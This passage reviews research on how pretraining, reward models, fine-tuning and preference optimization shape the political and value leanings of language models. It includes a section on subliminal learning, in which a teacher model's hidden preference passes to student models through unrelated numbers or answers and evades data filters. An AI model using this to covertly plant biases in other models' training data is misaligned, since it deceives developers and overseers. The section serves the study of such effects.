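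Researchers can test a reward model for political leaning by having it score statements. This avoids some difficulties of polling a chatbot, such as refusals. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. They asked for statements of similar length and style.

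Three existing reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average than the right-leaning ones. The gap was wider in the larger models. But the models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* reports that the researchers suspected the people who rated the answers had introduced the leaning, so they trained new reward models without such ratings. They trained Pythia base models in three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: science questions, claims about subjects in Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher. The gap usually grew with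 model size here too, and this comparison is fairer because the models came from one family.

Fulay and colleagues largely ruled out political material in the datasets as the explanation for this. They found political content in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed it before training. One of the few examples with a possible leaning was a question about recent global warming whose correct answer was "human actions".

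Writing style might also explain the leaning. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained "not" more often, a reward model could learn to score both lower. The researchers tested this with a much simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the leaning on the facts written by language models but not on the other three datasets, so style probably explains only a small part of the result.

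That check covers only the reward models trained on true and false statements. For the three existing ones, the style of the political statements could still affect the scores. In one published pair, the left-leaning statement is a promise that clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is a complaint that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. A reward model that favors a positive tone would score the first higher regardless of its politics. The left-leaning statements may also be more recognizably partisan, since a small language model classified them as liberal with an average probability of 0.81, but the right-leaning ones as conservative with only 0.65.

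The facts may also favor the left on some subjects, so that a model trained on truth moves left. The left lean was especially strong on climate, energy and labor unions, and it also appeared on average for immigration, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes. Climate fits this explanation well. Labor unions and taxes fit it less well, since people who accept the same facts can still disagree about how much power unions should have or how high taxes should be. Fulay and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

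The remaining explanation is that the leaning was already in the Pythia models. Their pretraining corpus, The Pile, leans left by Ceron and colleagues' count. Training on facts might have left that leaning in place. Alternatively, the base models might associate truth with left-leaning text, so that rewarding truth also rewards left-leaning text. Communications of the ACM mentions such an association as a possibility.

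An experiment could distinguish these two versions by training the same base models to reward false statements. If the reward models then leaned right, the likely cause would be an association between truth and the left. If they still leaned left, the preference would be independent of truth. The cause of the lean is still unknown. The 11 out of 12 result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all 12 reward models were pretrained on the same text.

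### Reward models and demographic groups

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, studied which groups of people have opinions similar to those of reward models. Elle had seven reward models score every answer option for the OpinionQA questions, then converted the scores into shares proportional to exp(r), where r is an option's score. Elle compared each model's resulting opinion distribution with those of American groups, using Santurkar and colleagues' method.

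Overall similarity to people depended mostly on the reward model. On a second dataset, PRISM, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the ranking of groups from most to least similar was mostly consistent across reward models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The reward models most resembled people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference.

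This is almost the opposite of Santurkar and colleagues' finding for OpenAI's tuned chat models, which were closest to liberals and well-educated people. It looks more like their results for base models, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attributed largely to random answering. The same artifact could occur here if a reward model scores all the options similarly, since their shares will then be nearly equal.

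The conversion from scores to shares also depends on the scale of the scores. If two options' scores differ by 1, their shares are 73% and 27%. Doubling both scores changes the shares to 88% and 12%, though the favored option stays the same. Some of the variation in similarity between reward models may therefore reflect scale rather than opinion. Elle's findings are stronger evidence that reward models from different developers have something in common than that these models reflect Southerners' views.

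### What a reward model inherits

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated how much a reward model retains of the language model it is built on. The study built on earlier work in which members of the team had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favored versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

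To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 variations of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "friends" and "love"). For "the best thing", Llama-based models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", as it should if the scores reflect something like values. The differences were of medium size by the usual standards of psychology (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

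The same split appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words. Both the instruction-tuned and base versions showed it, so it must have begun in pretraining. In a further comparison of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, Llama favored "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma in all 21 pairings, and the difference generally grew with model size.

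Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings, to test whether preference data can erase the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. They also varied the size of a second dataset from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons and found that it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate the gap. The choice of dataset had little effect.

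Even that amount of data did not always close the gap. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion words even more than the Gemma one did, and it still differed from the Llama one at the largest amount of data. Another team trained Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a clear gap remained between those too. That team's method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's preferences as well.

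These experiments tested only single-word answers, and preferring "freedom" to "love" is not a political position. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed, which is a common way to save computing power but may make an inherited preference harder to remove. Still, the controlled comparison shows that two reward models trained on the same raters' judgments can end up with different preferences.

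The starting model can therefore influence RLHF in two ways, through the penalty for moving away from it and through the reward model. Xiao and colleagues' preference matching removes only the first. If a developer trains a Llama model with a Gemma-based reward model, the two influences may even conflict.

### How much comes from the raters

None of these studies measures how much of a reward model's preferences comes from the raters and how much from the base model. The closest estimate is from the team's earlier work, in which the choice of base model, Llama or Gemma, accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently ten reward models ranked words. The other 73% includes the effects of the preference data, but also of model size, training method and chance. Neither number includes anything that all ten reward models had in common, whether from similar raters or similar web text.

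The balance between raters' preferences and the starting model's leanings probably depends on the subject. Raters make many comparisons on everyday helpfulness, and reward models predict their choices about as often as two raters agree with each other, so raters have most of the influence there. Where comparisons are scarce, as they probably are for political opinions, the starting model's leanings have more influence. Fulay and colleagues' results fit this view, since their Pythia reward models favored left-leaning statements without having learned from any rater's preferences.

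Raters' recorded choices favor agreement, which is direct evidence that raters contribute to sycophancy. The evidence that they contribute to left or right leanings is much weaker. Young, educated raters may well have passed on some of their politics, but none of these studies changed the raters' politics while keeping the starting model the same.

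## Experiments that vary the opinions in post-training data

Researchers can test how post-training data affects a model's opinions by training copies of one model on different data and comparing them. Bhatia and colleagues did this first with popular datasets that happen to take different stances, then with pairs of answers designed to take opposite stances. Liu and colleagues mixed the opinions of two groups of Americans in exact proportions, which let them test whether a model reproduces an imbalance in the data or amplifies it.

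### Measuring value drift

Bhatia and colleagues took their test questions from PRISM, a collection that includes 8,100 prompts about values from people in 75 countries. They had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts as questions and removed purely factual ones, such as "what is the current immigration rate?" They kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, climate change action and the death penalty. One of the 550 questions is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

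Each model answers every question five times in free text. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes, or is neutral toward the topic. The stance is toward the topic rather than the question, so answering "no" to stopping immigration counts as support for immigration. Averaging these probabilities over the answers and questions gives the model's share of each stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

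They describe a change between two points in training with two numbers:

drift magnitude = share of a stance at the end − share of that stance at the start

drift time = steps until the share is close to its highest or lowest value / total steps

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that value. If support for immigration rises from 30% to 45% and gets close to its peak after 600 of 6,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.15, or 15 percentage points, and the drift time is 0.1.

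### What supervised fine-tuning changes

The researchers started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They trained each on two SFT datasets. One was the English part of WildChat, with about 256,000 training examples from real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. The other was Alpaca, with about 47,000 instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model.

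The smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 points after training on WildChat, and it reached that level within the first 9% of training. The researchers saved WildChat models every 500 steps, so 9% is roughly the earliest they could have seen the change, which may have happened sooner. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca, its neutral share rose by only 1 point, while its support for immigration rose by 15.

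These differences match the stances in the data. The researchers searched each dataset for examples similar to their test questions and found that 72% of those in WildChat were neutral, whereas 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% set out several views. A model trained on WildChat therefore learned its neutrality largely from GPT-3.5's refusals.

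Alpaca's supportive stance is harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues link it to the known tendency of machine-written training data to be agreeable. Several of their topics have progressive names, such as "climate change action" and "gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights", so a model that endorses whatever it is asked about would look progressive on them but conservative on the death penalty.

### Ordinary preference data

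The researchers next trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets: HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues, and UltraFeedback, in which a model rated other models' answers. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is similar to DPO but doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model. It compares the two answers' average log probability per token and trains the model to favor the preferred answer by a set margin.

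They conclude that preference optimization on these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift". The table shows how many percentage points the share of supportive answers rose after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Some of these changes are too large to call minimal. SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points and support for immigration by 18, more than the 15 points from SFT on Alpaca. DPO barely changed support for immigration, but neutral answers fell by 12 points and opposing answers rose by 10. A fairer summary is that ordinary preference data moved stances less than WildChat did, by amounts that varied with the topic and method.

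Bhatia and colleagues give a plausible reason why the changes weren't larger. In most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so the pairs contain little direct information about which opinion to express. But this doesn't explain why support for climate action rose so much. One possible reason, suggested by Shapira and colleagues' theorem, is that a stance can spread if the answers expressing it happen to be better in other ways.

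### Pairs with opposite stances

To test what preference optimization does when the stances clearly differ, the researchers had a large Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting the topic and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answer as preferred throughout one version of the data and the opposing answer throughout the other.

The next table shows how much the share of answers with the preferred stance changed, in percentage points, averaged over the 11 topics.

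| Starting model | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Llama 3B or Qwen 4B after Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Llama 3B or Qwen 4B after Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

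The paper reports identical drift magnitudes for both models, which is almost certainly a copying error, so the last two rows could belong to either model.

DPO had a large effect on the models trained on WildChat, so preference optimization can override the stances that SFT set. Bhatia and colleagues report that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already takes but moves it only partway toward stances it rarely takes. The Qwen results fit this pattern, since opposing answers increased about half as much as supportive ones. The Llama results don't, because opposing answers increased more on average than supportive ones. On abortion, DPO raised the Llama model's opposing answers by 90 points.

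PPO barely changed the stances of the models trained on WildChat, which the researchers attribute to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model. When they weakened the penalty, stances moved further. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PPO moved the Alpaca model 36 points toward opposition. The models' existing answers may also matter, because PPO can only reinforce answers that a model produces, and after WildChat the models rarely opposed anything. The Alpaca model must have opposed immigration in at least 13% of its answers, since DPO later reduced its opposition by that much.

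Differences in learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also weaken the comparison between methods. Following recommendations from earlier work, the researchers gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so some of DPO's apparent strength may come from this setting.

### Mixing two groups' opinions

In the pairs Bhatia and colleagues constructed, the preferred stance is always the same. Real data is usually mixed, and Liu and colleagues tested what a model learns from a mixture. They chose OpinionQA questions where two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. There were 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for people with more and less education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

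They trained on half of the questions, the "covered" ones, in 25 reworded versions each, and left the other half "uncovered". For each pair of groups they built 11 training sets, in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. They varied the mixture only in the last stage of each path and used an even mixture in any earlier stages.

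SFT had to come first because the base models could not answer the test meaningfully. They chose the first option on at least 95% of the questions, regardless of its content.

The agreement score measures which group a trained model sides with. For Democrats and Republicans, it is:

agreement = D / (D + R)

D is the number of questions on which the model gives the Democrats' most common answer, and R is the number on which it gives the Republicans'. Answers that match neither group don't count. If p is the Democratic share of the training answers, the amplification score is:

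amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

For example, a Llama model trained by SFT on 60% Democratic answers had an agreement score of 0.72, meaning that 72% of its answers that matched either party matched the Democrats. Its amplification was therefore 12 points. Another Llama model, trained on 40% Democratic answers, scored 0.26, so it amplified the Republican majority by 14 points. More one-sided mixtures leave less room for amplification. Averaged over the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%, the highest possible amplification is 25 points.

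The table shows the amplification scores in points, averaged over those mixtures, the three models and the three pairs of groups.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions covered in training, models amplified the imbalance in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path. On uncovered questions, average amplification was negative, but the models still leaned toward the group that supplied more of the training answers. This lean grew mostly as the group's share rose from 30% to 70%, then leveled off. Training on some questions therefore also shifted the opinions models expressed on others, but more weakly.

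Paths ending in GRPO amplified least, probably because a model learns little from GRPO when all of its sampled answers choose the same option. DPO makes a model more certain of its answers, which would leave even less variety for a later GRPO stage. If so, the path of SFT, DPO and then GRPO scored low because its models started out balanced and the last stage changed them less, so the low score is not a sign of fairness.

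### How much of the amplification is real

The agreement score counts only a model's most probable answer, which can exaggerate amplification. Suppose a model trained on 60% Democratic answers gives the Democratic option a 60% probability on every question. Its probabilities match the training mixture, but its most probable answer is always Democratic, so its agreement score is 1 and its amplification is 40 points.

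Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, measuring whether these were closer to the real distribution of Democrats' or Republicans' answers. Amplification shrank, most for SFT, but didn't disappear.

This check is less decisive than it seems, because the two parties' real answers are often similar. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first of two options. A model that gives this option a probability of 60% is 5 points away from the Democrats and 15 from the Republicans. The difference between these distances is 10 points, the same as the gap between the parties, so the model's agreement score is again 1, even though it has only copied a 60% mixture.

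The models' confidence helps distinguish copying from amplification. The researchers measured it on a scale from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when the model is certain. After training on an even mixture, confidence was below 0.25 for SFT alone and about 0.7 when DPO followed. SFT may therefore mostly copy the mixture into the model's probabilities, and the imbalance may grow when the model has to give one answer. DPO also makes the probabilities more one-sided. A user would see the difference if a chatbot sampled its answers, but not if it always gave the most probable one.

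A more serious reason for doubt is that the effect usually reversed when the researchers reversed the order of the options in the test, so that models trained on more Democratic answers chose more Republican ones. The models had evidently learned which option numbers to choose at least as much as which opinions to hold. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, particularly after DPO or GRPO.

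A preference for certain numbers could also explain part of the spread to uncovered questions. For instance, the evangelical Protestants' answer had the higher number on 67% of the covered questions about religion. A model could learn to favor high numbers from these questions and then favor them on new ones.

In other checks, amplification persisted with different random seeds, with slightly reworded prompts, and when all of the model's weights were trained instead of a small added set. It also persisted when training started from models that were already assistants, and when a general-knowledge dataset supplied five times as many examples as the opinion questions.

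### Reasoning before answering

Amplification largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before they chose an option. To create the training examples, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each question with one group's answer and had it write 60 to 120 words of reasoning that led to that answer. After this training, the models' agreement scores rose roughly in line with the mixture. For example, when 70% of the training answers were Democratic, the models sided with the Democrats about 70% of the time. On questions that the training data did not cover, the mixture had less influence than it did without reasoning.

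The researchers don't establish why reasoning has this effect. One possibility is that a model that answers immediately gives whichever option is more probable, which favors the larger group over many questions. Written reasoning could begin by favoring either side, depending on the question, and the model then answers accordingly. Consistent with this, the models were almost certain of their answers once they had finished reasoning.

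Reasoning made the models copy the imbalance more closely. The models in this experiment learned from arguments that GPT-5.4 had written to fit a given conclusion, so the result may not carry over to current reasoning models, which learn much of their reasoning from tasks with checkable answers.

### Why balanced data does not always restore balance

Liu and colleagues tested whether further training on evenly mixed data can balance a model that already leans one way. They used 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Each model reached an even split after a second round of SFT in which between 40% and 60% of the answers were Democratic. DPO on evenly mixed pairs left the models close to where they had started.

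The difference follows from what each method optimizes. SFT trains a model to predict the answers in the data. If half of those answers are Democratic and half are Republican, the best prediction assigns 50% probability to each, regardless of the model's earlier opinion.

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. At that optimum, the model's odds of giving an answer are its starting odds multiplied by r^(1/β), where r is the odds that the preference pairs favor that answer. If the pairs are evenly mixed, r is 1 and the optimal odds equal the starting odds.

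Liu and colleagues set β, the penalty weight, to 0.1. By this rule, balancing a model that gives the Democratic answer 90% of the time requires about 55% of the pairs to favor the Republican answer, and balancing one that starts at 99% requires about 61%. Real training usually requires a larger share because it stops before reaching the optimum. One model whose SFT answers had all been Republican returned to a roughly even split when 70% of the DPO pairs favored the Democratic answer.

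GRPO has a similar problem when the rewards are evenly mixed. For each question, the researchers picked one party's answer at random as the correct one and rewarded the samples that matched it. With an even mixture, each answer is rewarded as often as it is penalized, so the updates cancel out on average. If a model always gives the same answer, its samples never include the alternative for GRPO to reward. The model trained with SFT on only Republican answers still leaned Republican after GRPO, even when the researchers rewarded only Democratic answers.

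Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were generally the hardest to rebalance. After SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, four of the 11 Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models did not reach an even split at any mixture. This path had the lowest amplification in the earlier experiment, so a path that adds little skew can still preserve an existing one.

The researchers also found that the opinions hardest to change, whether by prompts or by further training, were generally those a model had acquired in its first stage of training and kept through the later stages.

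### Opinions that pass through unrelated data

A model can pick up another model's preferences from text that never mentions them, so removing all opinions from post-training data may not prevent skew. This matters because models write much of today's post-training data. Training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher, is called distillation.

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a 2026 paper, describes the standard example. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves owls, then have it continue short sequences of numbers. They train a student model, which starts from the same base model, on these sequences without showing it the prompt. Afterwards, the student often names owls when asked about animals, and it mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

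The effect can be large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in which the teacher had a preference for cats. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers. The figure was 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, so fine-tuning on numbers did not by itself cause the preference.

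*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. In this account, training the student to write the same numbers produces a similar shift in the student, which affects everything it writes, including what it says about animals.

Subliminal learning works most consistently when the teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found transfer between small base models that had started from different random weights, and in both directions between two models of different sizes.

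Filtering the data offers limited protection, since researchers had already removed visible references to the preference in most of these experiments. Jürß and Liò (2026) note in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* that none of the defenses tested in earlier work on a related effect reliably detected or removed such a bias. Jürß and Liò could often identify the topic of the bias by comparing the data with clean examples, but they were much less accurate when they didn't know which model had written the data.

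Loving owls is much simpler than having a view on immigration, and a stance may not transfer as easily as a topic. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared student models whose teacher models loved something with students whose teachers hated it. Students named the color crimson as their favorite 65% of the time when the teacher loved it and 3% of the time when the teacher hated it. But even the students of teachers that hated crimson gave it a higher probability than the base model did. A teacher with strong views on immigration might therefore make a student more likely to bring up the subject without passing on the whole opinion.

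Liu and colleagues tested political and religious opinions more directly. From their Llama models, they chose pairs of teachers with the same training path that sided with opposite groups. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three datasets, WinoGrande (common sense), MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) or GSM8K (arithmetic problems). They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, the students, on the answers, and subtracted the agreement score of one teacher's student from that of the opposite teacher's student.

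| | Gap on covered questions | Gap on uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
| Llama students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

On average, the gaps were in the expected direction for every kind of student, dataset, pair of groups and training path, but they were small. On covered questions, the students reproduced between 2% and 9% of the difference between their teachers. The OLMo students had the largest gap on these questions even though their teacher was a Llama model, so the effect did not require student and teacher to share a model family.

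Some of this transfer may again involve option numbers rather than opinions. WinoGrande has two numbered options, and the teachers chose "1" from 13% to 95% of the time, although it was correct for 51% of the questions. A student could easily copy such a habit and apply it to opinion questions, which also have numbered options. This habit can't be the full explanation, because the gap also appeared with MMLU, where the options have letters, and with GSM8K, where the teachers wrote out their solutions. MMLU covers some social science, so its answers might contain traces of political opinion, but GSM8K's arithmetic solutions are unlikely to.

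A model's preferences can also pass to another model through the choice of training data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* describes a method called logit-linear selection, in which researchers select pairs from an existing preference dataset instead of generating new text. They choose pairs according to how well they agree with a biased teacher model, and a student model trained on those pairs acquires the bias. In principle, a developer who uses a model to filter training data could pass on that model's leanings in the same way.

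In all these experiments the preference comes from a model, so they don't test whether human raters can pass on their politics by choosing between neutral answers. One small test with raters from four countries found no reliable sign that models adopted the opinions of the country whose raters they had learned from.

### Where the two main studies agree and differ

Both studies found that SFT readily changes a model's stances, that the direction depends on the answers in the data, and that later training often preserves part of that change. They seem to disagree about preference optimization. Bhatia and colleagues say it rarely changes a model's values when developers use standard datasets, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments, DPO moved a balanced Llama model to an agreement score of 0.75 when only 60% of the pairs favored the Democratic answer.

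The likely reason is that every pair in Liu and colleagues' data contrasts the two groups' opinions, whereas most pairs in standard datasets differ in style. DPO also had a large effect when Bhatia and colleagues used pairs with opposite stances. For a developer, the number of pairs that contrast two opinions may therefore matter more than the total size of the dataset.

The studies also use the word "amplify" differently. Bhatia and colleagues say DPO amplifies a stance when it strengthens one the model already takes. In their constructed data, the preferred response always takes the same stance, so a model trained on it can't become more lopsided than the data. Only Liu and colleagues test whether a model becomes more lopsided than its training data, and their strongest evidence comes from multiple-choice answers that depend on the order of the options. Nobody has shown this effect in free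 text. An experiment could test for it by training models on written answers split 60 to 40 between two stances and classifying many sampled replies, as Bhatia and colleagues do.

Another limit is that neither group trained a model with more than about 8 billion parameters, and commercial chatbots are far larger. The opinions of larger models might be harder to change, or larger models might learn a new mixture of opinions from fewer examples.

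Liu and colleagues used survey results to decide which answers counted as preferred, and Bhatia and colleagues used the instructions they had given the model that wrote the answers, so neither study used the choices of real raters with known politics. Real raters also weigh accuracy, clarity and tone, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of their politics on their choices. To measure that, researchers could have Democrats and Republicans judge the same pairs of answers, then train identical models on each group's choices.

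## Models compared before and after post-training

Developers of open models often release both a base model and the assistant they made from it. Because the two share the same pretraining, researchers can ask both the same questions and attribute any difference in their answers to post-training. This lets them study models that companies distribute, not just small ones trained for an experiment. But the comparison measures only the combined effect of post-training, so it can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference optimization. It also can't show whether the developer intended the change.

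The weak point in comparing models before and after post-training is the base model. Base models often answer survey questions almost at random, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, and random answers look neutral. If a leaning appears only in the assistant, post-training may have created it, or the base model may already have had it without the survey detecting it.

### Comparisons on political questions

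Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each. Most of the tests placed the chatbots left of center. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the center, but so did answers picked at random. About 42% of the base models' replies were unusable, and in a sample of their replies that Rozado checked by hand, the automated classifier's labels matched Rozado's only 56% of the time. Rozado therefore called the base-model result inconclusive. Rozado also pointed out that a leaning could come from pretraining but appear only after fine-tuning teaches a model to answer questions, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.

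In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had each model vote 100 times between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Among the base models, Qwen1.5-72B chose Biden every time, Llama-3-70B 85 times and Mixtral 47 times. The post-trained versions of all three chose him every time. The researchers also asked for written answers about each candidate's policies and scored their tone with a dictionary of positive and negative words. When the question was simply what the policies were, answers about Biden's scored 0.127 points more positive than answers about Trump's in the base models and 0.184 points more positive after post-training, so about two thirds of the gap existed before post-training. When the question was about the policies' harms, only a tenth of the gap existed before post-training.

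Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put models on the same scale as American voters, using policy questions from a large election survey. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged −3.06. The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 7B scored near the center, while Llama 3.1 70B was already at −1.73. After post-training, all three scored about −2.75, a shift to the left of 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama.

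These base models usually gave the same answer when the researchers reversed the options, so they were not choosing at random. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, which always picked the first option. The other three may still have favored a particular word. A model that answers "Support" to every question passes the reversal check, and it scores near the center if the questions mix liberal and conservative proposals. The base models did give a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the post-trained models were about as ideologically consistent as strong partisans.

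Across the two studies, all three base models with about 70 billion parameters leaned Democratic on at least one test, and the smaller base models mostly did not. This would be expected if pretraining produces some of the lean, and if small base models answer too poorly to show it, but three models is a small sample.

### Seven pairs of models judge international disputes

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used the same design to study favoritism between countries. They tested seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They gave the models short scenarios, such as one in which a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They filled in the names of 28 pairs of countries, ran everything in English, French and Chinese,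 and averaged over both orders of the names. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, and their main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which answers usually reversed along with the question.

They report log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a model favors China over the other country. A value of 0 means even odds, +1 means about 2.7 to 1, and +2.91 means about 18 to 1. The table shows the four Chinese models' results in English. The percentages are the average log-odds converted into the chance that a model favors China in a typical case.

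| Model | Base | After post-training | Chance of favoring China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | 46% → 95% |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | 19% → 48% |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | 44% → 54% |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | 38% → 33% |

Three of the four Chinese models moved toward China. The three Western models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) all moved away from it, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training shifted six of the seven models in the direction associated with the developer's country or region.

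The six-to-one split is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would happen one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives about one in thirty. Qwen is the only model that ended up clearly favoring China. For the Western companies, the "developer's direction" means only away from China, and the French model, Mistral, disfavored France in English. GLM's base model behaved so unlike the others that the researchers suspect it had already been trained on some assistant-style data. Yi seemed to move toward China until the researchers corrected for its tendency to open answers with a bracket.

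Qwen is the strongest case. Its preference persisted across three rewordings of the question, and an instruction to be as neutral as possible reduced it by only about half. Among invented countries, Qwen favored the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, so the preference doesn't depend on facts about real countries. But when Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning first, its log-odds fell to +0.84, and it ultimately chose China and the other country almost equally often.

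The base model's neutrality is also hard to interpret. Bladon and Bent note that the model put almost all of its probability on the two permitted letters, and that the test clearly works on the post-trained version. Neither fact shows that the base model understood the scenarios, since a model that picked letters at random would also score near zero. They acknowledge that base models may have leanings the test doesn't detect.

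After post-training, the language of the prompt made the largest difference for Mistral, whose score for France was −1.46 in English and +0.45 in French. The odds of favoring France were therefore about 1 to 4 in English and 1.6 to 1 in French. The size of this difference is uncertain because Mistral put only 9% of its probability on the two letters in English, compared with 60% in French. The paper's table also lists positive scores for France in French for five other models, including +0.57 for Gemma, although the paper describes Mistral's as the only one. Chinese prompts made five of the seven post-trained models more favorable to China, but on average the change was not reliably larger than in the base models.

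*PowerBench* (2026) found a different pattern using another measure. It compared how often models refuse requests when the user is on China's side and the target is on America's, and when the sides are reversed. The researchers expected the bias to follow the developer's country, but American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction for every type of request. Favoring a country in a dispute and refusing to help someone act against it may be separate tendencies.

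### Looking inside one model

Because a base model may have a leaning that doesn't show in its answers, some researchers examine its internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents text as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something about the text from those numbers. The weights it learns define a direction, and the further a list of numbers lies along that direction, the more confident the prediction.

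Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on the post-trained version of this model as it read 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one tweet from each party, the probe at layer 18 scored the Republican one higher about 94% of the time. To test whether the probe's direction affects what the model writes, Tam shifted the model's activations along it during generation. After a shift to the left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive coverage, and after a shift to the right, it wrote "be a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a real Republican congressman. Other shifts didn't change the position or reversed it, so the direction influences the text but doesn't fully control it.

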